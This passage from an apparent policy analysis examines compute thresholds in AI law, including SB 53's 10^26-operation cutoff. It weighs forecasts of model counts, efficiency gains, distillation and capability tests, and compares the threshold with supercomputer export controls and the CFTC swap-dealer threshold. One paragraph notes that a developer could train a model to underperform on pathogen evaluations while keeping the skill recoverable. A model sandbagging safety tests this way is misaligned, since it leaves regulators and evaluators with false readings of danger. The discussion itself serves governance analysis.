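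The report would also let the state set a new compute number, a cap on the share of compute that developers devote to AI systems that do AI research. Developers would tell the state every quarter how they divide their compute. This would be a much greater power than adjusting a reporting threshold, since a regulator could slow a company's research by lowering the cap. Wiblin notes that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed several of the recommendations but did not mention the cap. Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan, expects companies to challenge it on free speech, California's reach beyond its borders and the fairness of shutdown orders. None of these challenges depends on who sets the 10^26 threshold.

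### Export limits on fast computers

US export controls on high-performance computers are the best historical test of a revisable threshold in computing. Officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced it would raise the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. Two years later it sorted countries into four tiers, with different limits for each.

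About 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, were in the third tier. Exporters needed a licence to sell them a computer above these limits:

| Change announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
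| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

For almost four years, officials left the limits alone. They then raised them five times in 30 months, which Congress could hardly have done by statute. This is good evidence that an executive branch can move quickly once it decides to. The direction of the changes is less reassuring, because every change in the table was an increase. If ordinary computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they became about 18 times faster over the whole period, but officials raised the civilian limit 27-fold and the military limit 95-fold.

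Congress tried to slow down increases in the threshold. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries. To raise that level, the President had to send Congress a report justifying the new one and then wait 180 days. The delay soon looked unreasonable. When Apple launched its Power Mac G4 desktop computer in August 1999, the faster versions exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, but the higher level announced in July could not take effect until January. Apple ran advertisements boasting that the government had classified its computer as a weapon. In late 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

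The required reports did little to improve the reasoning. GAO had already criticised the 1995 decision in a 1998 review. Officials had relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers below certain speeds had become too widely available for the government to control. GAO found that the study lacked the evidence to support this. The study also didn't assess what countries of concern could do with faster computers, although officials had requested that assessment.

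Later decisions had the same gap. In 1999 GAO found that the President's report to Congress did not fully cover two subjects the law required, the military uses of computers at the new levels and the effect on national security. In 2002 it made a similar criticism of the rise to 190,000 MTOPS, in a report titled *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*. The duty to give reasons allowed GAO to expose weak justifications, but it didn't stop the increases.

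Officials reasonably argued that refusing to sell a computer the buyer can easily get elsewhere achieves little and loses American manufacturers business. But availability only shows whether a control will work, not whether the computer is dangerous. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it raised the 10^26 threshold because many developers had passed it, without checking what the newly exempt models could do.

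In December 2000, GAO also called the measure itself, MTOPS, outdated and reported that buyers could link many slower computers together to get the performance the controls were meant to deny them. The Commerce Department replaced the measure in 2006, more than five years later, though the executive branch had revised the number five times in under three years. This supports the advice from Bommasani and colleagues that a law should provide from the start for changing the metric.

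More recent chip controls show that a regulator can also tighten a threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they computed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed quickly but exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the rule. A year later, Commerce removed the data-exchange test and restricted both chips.

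This was probably possible because the government cared more about China's access to chips than about lost sales, and because anyone could see from Nvidia's product specifications how it had stayed within the rule. A regulator responsible for an AI reporting threshold would have a harder time, because a developer just below the threshold doesn't have to report anything. If lawmakers want the regulator to be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it, they should also let it demand information from developers below it, as Commerce did when it surveyed likely developers in January 2024.

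## Whether a fixed compute threshold ends up covering too many models or too few

Critics of fixed compute thresholds disagree about whether the thresholds will cover too many models or too few. Some expect training runs to keep growing, so that every year more models pass 10^26 operations and the regulator ends up reading reports about ordinary ones. Others expect developers to get more capability out of each operation, so that models worth reporting stay below the threshold. Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on which effect is larger.

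### Forecasts of how many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from a projection of the world's total AI compute and worked down to individual models. They assumed that the total grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a forecast of chip production and use, and 6.3-fold, the growth in recorded training compute from 2017 to 2023, with the lower figure given three times the weight. They allocated 40 percent of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent to training those for release in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.

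Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. That came to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for two models of Gemini Ultra's size or 24 models a tenth as large. A simulation then drew models at random from each size group until the compute ran out. They ran it 1,000 times with varying inputs and counted the models above each threshold.

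| Year | Total above 10^25 by year end | Total above 10^26 by year end | New above 10^26 that year | New within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 7 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 17 | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 23 | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 34 | 15 (7–35) |

The main figures are medians, and the ranges cover 90 percent of the simulations. The column for new models above 10^26 is the change in the median total from one year to the next.

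Erben, Negele and colleagues suggested that a threshold should capture only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On the median forecast, the EU's threshold of 10^25 already captured 23 models by the end of 2024, and the American threshold of 10^26 will capture more than 20 at the end of 2026.

Kumar and Manning conclude that any fixed threshold will capture more and more models, whereas a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, would capture a steady 14 to 16 a year. These figures overstate the difference, because the totals for fixed thresholds include every model ever released above them, while the relative threshold counts only the year's new ones. The difference is still large when only new models are counted, with the fixed threshold of 10^26 going from 7 a year to 34 while the relative one stays flat. The total matters more to a regulator that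 supervises models for as long as they are in use, and the annual number matters more to one that mainly receives a report at each release, as under SB 53.

The number of models covered by the relative threshold also stays steady largely because the simulation spreads models out below the largest one in roughly the same way every year. The actual number varied more, with developers releasing 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023.

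### How the forecast has held up

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the range it produced. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had also used those years to build the model. A somewhat better test is 2024, which they left out when fitting it. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps the most widely used database of AI models, counted 24. (Even here, they had set the size of the year's largest model by hand.)

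By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25, including two above 10^26. The total had grown by six in three and a half months. At that pace, about 20 a year, it would have reached roughly 45 by December, matching the median forecast.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar numbers in a separate forecast, based on investment in the largest training run, chip prices and the length of a run. It projects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. In a conservative scenario, where investment stalls after developers finish the clusters already under construction, there would be about 10 in 2027 and 61 in 2030. An aggressive scenario gives about 80 and 528. The two forecasts agree partly because they use the same database, so any errors in it affect both.

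Computing power may grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kumar and Manning combined two sources, one assuming that the stock of chips grows 2.25-fold a year and the other 6.3-fold. Chip sales are not the same as compute in use, but the newer figure is much closer to the lower estimate. If total compute grew 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold, developers would have about half as much in 2028. There would be fewer large models, though the number above any fixed threshold would still rise.

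None of these counts shows how many models a law covers. Some developers release models only in China, where EU and US rules don't apply. Some large models generate only images or video and may not qualify as general-purpose. Kumar and Manning also point out that a company that modifies someone else's model may come under the rules, but they didn't try to count such cases.

### A weakness in the counts themselves

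When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, Epoch AI estimates the figure from the model's benchmark scores. This works well enough if most developers are about equally efficient, but it overestimates the compute of a developer that is far more efficient than the rest. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and it scores as well as other companies' models trained with 2 × 10^26. An estimate based on scores would put it near 2 × 10^26, and the database would list it as over the American threshold when it is under.

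The database would then show too many models crossing the threshold for the same reason that capable models were staying below it. In December 2026, one developer said something like this had been happening to its own models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses compute and gives the company's record of pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any later training. The post was a reply to OpenAI, whose chief scientist had proposed using this loss to set common limits on development.

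The same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some Claude models used considerably less than 10^26. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish admitted that publishing this would help competitors but thought it had become too important to keep secret.

This is the best evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models, but it is thin. Anthropic gave no figure for any single model and published no accounting method, and "most" could mean just over half or nearly all. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. That removes the most obvious loophole, but the totals may still leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training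 data, or to train a larger model whose outputs the smaller one learned from.

The wording is also compatible with Anthropic's best models being over the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov makes an informed guess that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took fewer. If he is right, SB 53 covers the strongest model Anthropic sells at any given time but not some of the models just behind it, a few of which led the field when they came out.

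Kaplan predicts that a developer that put no limits on its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever doing a training run above 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese-language account of the post. If so, a threshold fixed at 10^26 would end up covering only the less efficient companies.

The leading developers probably won't keep their training runs below the threshold of 10^26 operations, because better methods make large runs more valuable as well as small ones. Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the threshold. The largest developers' best models will therefore probably stay above the threshold for some time, while a growing number of good models from the same companies and others stay below it.

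### How fast efficiency is rising

How quickly models fall below a fixed threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate vary widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to put AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, more than twice the 2.7-fold rate that Scharre reported in 2024.

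At the sixfold rate, a model trained with about 10^25 operations in January 2027 could match one trained with 10^26 in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53. At Scharre's rate, reaching that point would take until January 2028.

The choice of starting model affects such estimates. Many observers think the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient training. Matching those models with a fraction of the compute is fairly easy, so it is weak evidence of how fast the best methods are improving. For a reporting threshold, though, the reason a capability now takes less compute is irrelevant, because a smaller developer can reach it either way.

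Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from 13 OpenAI models that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't show that efficiency is now rising seven times as fast, because the figure doesn't separate better methods from larger runs, and 机器之心 reports that a broad index of capabilities did not accelerate to the same degree.

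### The proposal for 10^25

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a lower threshold for federal rules, covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. According to IT之家, McCandlish says the company has recommended this threshold since June and that it described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He also blames the higher threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. California's review reportedly also found that the incident fell outside SB 53's scope.

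Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add about 53 models by the end of 2026, according to Kumar and Manning's median estimates, before the company tests exclude any. This would roughly restore the coverage California chose in 2025, but only temporarily. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, legislators would need to lower the threshold to 10^24 by the spring of 2028 to restore that coverage again.

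Some critics suspect that leading AI companies ask for common rules because the rules suit them. Infobae's opinion column *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) asks who gains when OpenAI and Anthropic call for shared limits. It says a company loses customers if it slows down alone but, by the companies' own account, not if they slow down together. In September, four paying subscribers made a similar complaint in a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

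The column is about slowing development and doesn't discuss the 10^25 threshold, but the suspicion it raises is easy to apply to the threshold too. Anthropic's proposal would impose much heavier duties than SB 53, including independent evaluation, a security programme and a government power to block dangerous releases. Suppose these cost a developer $20 million a year. That is 2 percent of a challenger's $1 billion research budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, $20 million is about 0.05 percent of its annual spending on compute and infrastructure.

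McCandlish replies that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If Anthropic gets more capability from each operation than they do, more of its models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. This is plausible, although IT之家 notes that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. Covering extra models also costs less for a company that has already built a compliance department for its largest ones.

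The proposal would have little effect on small start-ups, because the company tests exempt them whatever they train. The objection that it would help incumbents is stronger for a challenger that spends just over $1 billion on research and has one model at 3 × 10^25, since that model would go from no duties to the full set. But most of the challenger's costs would come from the heavy duties. If a threshold of 10^25 triggered only SB 53's short transparency report, it would do little for incumbents.

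### What the count leaves out

If efficiency gains only let developers train the same kind of model with less compute, a regulator could manage the problem by lowering the threshold a little every year. But developers can also make models more capable in ways that total training compute barely reflects.

Distillation is the clearest case. If a developer spends 5 × 10^24 operations training a small model on the outputs of one that took 3 × 10^26, the small model's total is only 5 × 10^24, although it inherits some of the larger model's skill. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. Distillation explains only part of that difference. The followers also copy methods that others have proved, buy similar training tasks for less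 and pick up ideas from published research.

A developer can also start from a model that someone else has released. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on its Data Insights page that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. California counts the original training run as well as later modifications, which partly addresses the problem but gives inconsistent results. A firm that makes small changes to a model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations appears to inherit the whole total, even if its own work took one percent of that, while a firm that greatly improves a model of 5 × 10^25 can stay under the threshold.

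The number of covered models also depends heavily on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated every such variant as a new model would cover many more models than the forecasts suggest.

The total leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions, which is about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. By the formula given earlier, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. A 500-token answer from that model takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If the model first works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much computation and will often be better on a hard problem, but the training total stays the same.

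Later training and longer reasoning can have a large effect on a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical pretraining loss. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 142.5, according to 机器之心. SB 53 counts the compute used for the reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason, but not the compute o1 uses when it reasons.

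Finally, the count leaves out most of what a large developer does with its chips. At the chip prices in the earlier example, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so Anthropic's spending in the third quarter would have paid for about 70 such runs. Much of that spending went to serving customers, but Kaplan also stresses that research needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could spend billions of dollars finding a better training method and then use it in a run too small to report.

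### How one threshold makes both mistakes

Both predictions can come true in the same year, as four invented models show. "Efficiency" here means capability per operation compared with a typical developer in 2025. Multiplying it by the number of operations used gives a rough measure of capability.

| Model | Operations used | Efficiency | Capability, in 2025 operations | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
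|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's largest | 10^27 | 6 | 6 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |
| The same developer's cheaper model | 8 × 10^25 | 6 | 4.8 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| A less skilled developer's largest | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| A distilled model | 5 × 10^24 | 60 | 3 × 10^26 | No | No |

Suppose the law should cover every model with a capability above 2 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 wrongly covers the less skilled developer's model and misses two that it should cover. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds the leading developer's lower-compute model, but it still misses the distilled one and also covers every weak model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Raising it to 2 × 10^26 excludes the less skilled developer's model but still misses the same two. No threshold classifies all four models correctly, because the weakest used more operations than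 two of the stronger ones.

Changing the threshold over time therefore can't solve the problem by itself, because reducing unnecessary reports means missing more of the necessary ones. As developers' methods diverge, both errors become more common at any threshold.

Whether an extra report is a mistake depends on whether the law is meant to cover dangerous models or only frontier models. If the capability achieved with 10^26 operations in 2025 counts as dangerous, the rule should cover the less skilled developer's model in the table, and the only errors are the models it misses. If the law is meant to cover only the frontier, a report on a model forty times weaker than the leader's wastes the regulator's time.

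For a law about catastrophic risk with a threshold of 10^26, the evidence available in December 2026 makes missing models a greater concern than covering too many. Forecasts put 24 to 30 models above that threshold by the end of the year, which a state office could handle if most of the reports are short. The true number may be lower if Epoch AI has overestimated some developers' compute. At 10^25, however, a median of 77 models is too many for the EU's heavier duties, at least if the Commission wants to look closely at each one.

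### What a revenue test would fix

SB 53 already uses a revenue test to exempt smaller developers from its heavier duties. If a similar test applied to every duty, a legislature could lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations without requiring reports from every start-up and university that reaches it. Fewer companies would have to report than the forecast model counts suggest, because a handful of companies train most of the large models.

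A company test would not help the law distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. In the table, it would probably exempt the less skilled developer if that developer were small, removing one unnecessary report, but it would do nothing about the distilled model. A revenue test also misses well-funded companies that have not yet sold anything. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by covering developers that exceed either the revenue figure or the research spending figure.

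A test based on research spending has the further advantage of including experiments that a count of training operations leaves out. A company that spent $5 billion finding better methods and then trained every model with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall below a compute threshold of 10^26 but clearly meet a spending test. A law could drop the compute threshold for companies that meet the spending test and ask them to report on all their most capable models. The difficulty is deciding which spending counts as AI research, because companies will interpret the term to their own advantage.

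### What a capability test would fix

A capability test addresses the cause of both mistakes because it measures capability directly, while compute only approximates it. A rule based on such a test would cover the distilled model but not the less skilled developer's model. The test could use a general index that combines many benchmarks, or tasks tied to a specific danger, such as finding security flaws.

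As 机器之心 recounts it, Kaplan makes a good argument that a general index would be harder for developers to manipulate than pretraining loss. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. To lower its score on a broad index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie to the evaluators. The argument is weaker for tests of specific dangers. A developer could train a model to do badly on questions about pathogens without losing many customers, and the skill might come back with a little retraining. The argument is also weaker for models used only inside a company, which can be the strongest ones. In November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. Neither forecast of model counts includes unreleased models.

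A fixed score would go out of date as well. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 in 2025, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 170 in June 2026. A threshold of 150 would have covered almost nothing when o3 appeared and most leading models a year or so later. But it would err only by covering a growing number of models, all of which had reached the chosen level. It would still cover models that reached that level with less compute.

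Test results are available only after training, which is still the serious drawback of relying on them, so Heim and Koessler would keep compute as a first filter and add other measures later in the review. A law could require a large developer to notify the regulator before any run above 10^25 operations, and then apply the heavier duties based on test results. The notification rule might cover 50 or 100 models, which is acceptable if a notification takes an afternoon.

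Someone has to run the tests, and the results have to reach the regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already tried a version of this. Its staff could share their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Companies have legitimate reasons to hide their methods from competitors, so a regulator would need a legal right to see the evidence in confidence to avoid relying on the evaluator's word.

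Even this combination misses a small company that distils a strong model with 5 × 10^24 operations, because that model falls below the filter and is never tested. Legislators could lower the filter further, but they would soon be requiring notifications from hundreds of developers. A less burdensome way to find such models would be to require a report after any serious incident, whatever the model's size. The regulator would learn of the danger late, though sooner than under a law that also applies its compute threshold to incident reports.

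## How far notional value and training compute are comparable

The swap dealer threshold is the closest precedent for the 10^26 compute threshold, since both began as provisional numbers that regulators never replaced. The precedent is useful only if notional value and training compute behave alike. They do while a legislature is writing the rule, but afterwards they differ a great deal, mainly in how fast they go out of date and how much a regulator can find out about them.

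### What the two measures share

Notional value and training compute are both crude proxies for danger, and firms know both early. The two sides agree on a swap's notional value when they sign it, so a dealer can keep a running total and stop before it reaches $8 billion. Similarly, a developer can set its compute budget before training.

In both fields, each firm works out whether the rule applies to it. Better Markets complained in 2018 that swap firms could judge for themselves which of their swaps counted as dealing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that compute rules also rely on developers' own figures, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. But every swap has a second party who knows its size, whereas a developer that trains a model on its own chips may be the only one who knows how much compute it used.

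### Entity-netted notionals

The CFTC's own economists have shown that notional value can be badly misleading. *Introducing ENNs* (2018), by Richard Haynes, John Roberts, Rajiv Sharma and Bruce Tuckman, proposed a corrected measure called entity-netted notionals. Baker and colleagues, including all four, later set out the calculation in detail.

The economists first convert every swap into the amount of five-year swaps that would carry the same interest-rate risk. They measure that risk by DV01, the change in a swap's value when interest rates move by a hundredth of a percentage point. On this basis, $100 million of ten-year swaps might count as $191 million, and $100 million of two-year swaps as $39 million. The economists then offset opposite positions between the same two firms and add up what remains across all pairs of firms to get the size of the market.

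A fund might hold $100 million of ten-year swaps that gain when rates fall and, with the same dealer, $200 million of two-year swaps that lose when rates fall. The swaps' total notional value is $300 million. In five-year equivalents, the positions are $191 million and $78 million in opposite directions, which net to $113 million.

The correction is much larger when applied to the whole US market for interest-rate swaps. The first set of figures in the table comes from the financial research site Finadium's summary of the 2018 paper, the second from the CFTC's *ENNs for Corporate CDS and FX Derivatives*, and the last from Baker and colleagues.

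| Date of figures | Notional value | In five-year equivalents | Entity-netted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | $179 trillion | $109 trillion | $15 trillion | 12-fold |
| September 2018 | $225 trillion | – | $15.4 trillion | 15-fold |
| Published in 2020 | $231 trillion | $115 trillion | $13.9 trillion | 17-fold |

Between the first row and the last, notional value rose by 29 percent while the netted figure fell by 7 percent. The two papers may not cover exactly the same products, but notional value is evidently an unreliable measure even of whether the market is growing.

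The correction also changes which firms look large. Swap dealers account for 76 percent of notional value but 55 percent of the netted total. Pension funds' share rises from 0.7 percent to 5.8 percent, counting only positions that gain when rates fall. Netting barely affects most users, because 92 percent of them hold swaps in only one direction.

For a firm near the $8 billion threshold, the correction would probably change the total much less than the 17-fold figure suggests. The regional bank in the earlier example arranges swaps for many local businesses and hedges them with one large dealer. Netting offsets only swaps between the same two firms, so the hedge wouldn't cancel any of the customers' swaps, and the bank's total would change only through the adjustment for maturity. The netted figures also measure positions outstanding on one date, while the threshold counts a year of new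 dealing.

In 2018 the CFTC considered replacing notional value in the threshold. The American Bankers Association suggested initial margin instead, and an association of energy credit managers thought netting was reasonable. Americans for Financial Reform defended notional value, partly because it doesn't depend on market prices or anyone's model. The group also argued that a firm's operational risk grows with its gross volume of business, even if the market risks cancel out.

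The Commission kept notional value, mainly because firms had already built systems around it, and said it might move to a risk-based measure later. A regulator can evidently be as reluctant to change what it measures as to change the threshold figure, even when its own economists have shown the measure's flaws and it has the data for an alternative. Legislators who treat training compute as a stopgap should expect the same reluctance.

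### Correcting compute for efficiency

The equivalent correction for training compute multiplies the raw number of operations by an efficiency factor, which AI companies call a compute multiplier. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told investors that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers build on one another. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations at a multiplier of 4 would therefore count as 2 × 10^26 and cross the American threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a related adjustment for models built from earlier ones.

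The two corrections need very different data. A firm can net its own swaps using only their terms, the names of its counterparties and current interest rates. The CFTC can do the same for the whole market because it receives the trade records. DV01 is also a standard measure, so two analysts with the same records should get nearly the same answer.

An efficiency factor depends on how good a model each training method produces from the same number of operations. The developer is best placed to test this but has good commercial reasons not to publish the result. A slide attributed to Anthropic's presentation to investors shows the company's multiplier for code rising from July 2024 to October 2026. Infobae reports that the vertical axis has no numbers, so even prospective investors could see only the shape of the curve. A footnote describes the points as internal approximations for illustration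 only. The slide also covers only pretraining, so its multiplier would exclude any gains from later training.

Outsiders can estimate efficiency from benchmark scores, as Ho and colleagues do, but a model has no scores until someone has trained it. Correcting compute this way therefore gives up the early notice that made compute attractive. Correcting a swap's notional value for maturity causes no such delay, because the parties settle both on the same day. A regulator could publish an industry-average efficiency factor in advance, but it would be too low for the most efficient developers, whose models are the most likely to fall below a compute threshold.

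### How fast the two thresholds age

At 3 percent inflation, a fixed dollar amount has lost nine-tenths of its real value when prices have risen tenfold, or when 1.03^t = 10. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln 10 / ln 1.03 = 2.303 / 0.0296 ≈ 78 years

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the estimate from Ho and colleagues, then 10^26 operations achieve after t years what 6^t times as many achieved at the start. That factor reaches ten when

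t = ln 10 / ln 6 = 2.303 / 1.792 ≈ 1.3 years

By this comparison, a compute threshold goes out of date about 60 times as fast as a dollar threshold. The sixfold rate is uncertain, but most of the gap remains under slower estimates. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that training costs were falling about fourfold a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. His figure may include cheaper chips as well as better methods.

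A dollar threshold can also become outdated faster than inflation alone would make it if the market it applies to is growing. Baker and colleagues put the global notional value of interest-rate swaps, broadly defined, at $481 trillion in mid-2018. ISDA's *Key trends in the size and composition of OTC derivatives markets* gives $665.8 trillion for interest-rate derivatives in mid-2025, which implies growth of nearly 5 percent a year.

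| What changes | Rate | Years until a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| General prices | Up 3% a year | 78 |
| Global notional value, interest-rate derivatives | Up 4.8% a year | 50 |
| Operations a dollar buys | Doubles every 2.1 years | 7 |
| Efficiency, Scharre's rate | Up 2.7-fold a year | 2.3 |
| Largest training run | Doubles every 7 months | 1.9 |
| Cost of a given capability, Amodei's rate | Down fourfold a year | 1.7 |
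| Efficiency, Ho and colleagues' rate | Up sixfold a year | 1.3 |

Swap volumes sometimes jump. According to ISDA's *SwapsInfo Full Year 2025 and the Fourth Quarter of 2025 Review*, the notional value of interest-rate derivatives traded in the United States rose 46 percent in 2025, partly because a new reporting rule revealed previously hidden amounts. Even at that rate, a tenfold increase would take about six years.

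If neither is updated, a dollar threshold gradually covers more than its drafters intended, as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports did, while a compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models.

This makes the CFTC's slow, careful study a poor model for AI. The Commission took six and a half years to set a permanent threshold after its 2012 rule. Over that time, 3 percent annual inflation would reduce the real value of a dollar threshold by less than a fifth. At Scharre's rate, the slower of the table's two efficiency estimates, 10^26 operations would by the end achieve what took about 600 times as many at the start. Neither rate is certain to last that long, but a regulator on that timetable would finish studying a generation of models long after developers had moved on to others.

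### What a regulator can find out

CFTC staff could use a year of trades to work out what would have happened under a threshold of $3 billion, $20 billion or $100 billion. They could also check their assumptions against firms they knew to be dealers. For example, 83 percent of registered dealers passed the ten-counterparty test that staff used to identify likely dealers.

These records had gaps, but staff at least knew what was missing. Of the 6,440 counterparties that seemed never to trade with a registered dealer, 1,780 had invalid identifiers, and some of those firms may have been counted more than once. The commodity swaps that staff had to leave out use different units, grades and delivery locations, and the industry has no standard way to convert them.

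The debate about compute has much less evidence to draw on. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations while criticising a proposed threshold of 10^25, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26. Both statements could be true if only the largest models are near 10^27, but outsiders have no records to check either one.

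Public counts of AI models are less complete further below the frontier. Epoch AI warns that its projections probably undercount models when a threshold is well below the largest ones, because developers publish less about smaller models. By contrast, the CFTC could see activity just below its threshold because swap repositories hold small trades as well as large ones.

Even with better data, the CFTC's method would be a poor way to judge a compute threshold. The Commission judged its threshold mainly by the share of the market it covered, which barely changed between $3 billion and $100 billion. That measure suits swaps because their risks roughly add up, so the firms with most of the swaps probably carry most of the risk to the financial system. A threshold of 10^26 might also cover a large share of training compute, since most of it goes into the largest models. But it could miss a small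 model that can help someone build a weapon, and that model is just as dangerous even if other developers used a thousand times as much compute.

### Adding up a firm's swaps or one model's operations

A swap firm has to include the swaps of any unregistered affiliates under common control in its 12-month total. It therefore can't avoid registration by splitting one large swap into ten small ones or by moving half its business to a subsidiary.

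Compute thresholds apply to one model at a time. A developer that trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each has used 9 × 10^26 in total, but none of the models crosses a threshold of 10^26. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but not the compute they use for separate models.

It makes sense to count compute separately for each model but add up notional value across a dealer's contracts, because ten weak models don't combine into one dangerous one, while a dealer with ten times as many customers can do roughly ten times as much harm if it fails or cheats them. However, counting each model separately leaves out most of the experiments that made the final model efficient. A yearly total for each developer would include those experiments, and a regulator could compare it with the number of chips the developer owns. It would also cover a company that ran thousands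 of small, harmless projects, so a high total would be more useful for deciding when to ask questions than for judging whether a developer's models are dangerous.

Swap firms can also lower their totals by turning away business as older swaps drop out of the 12-month count. The CFTC's *Order Establishing a New De Minimis Threshold Phase-In Termination Date* (2017) predicted that, without an extension, some firms would start changing their dealing in January 2018 to be under $3 billion by the end of that year.

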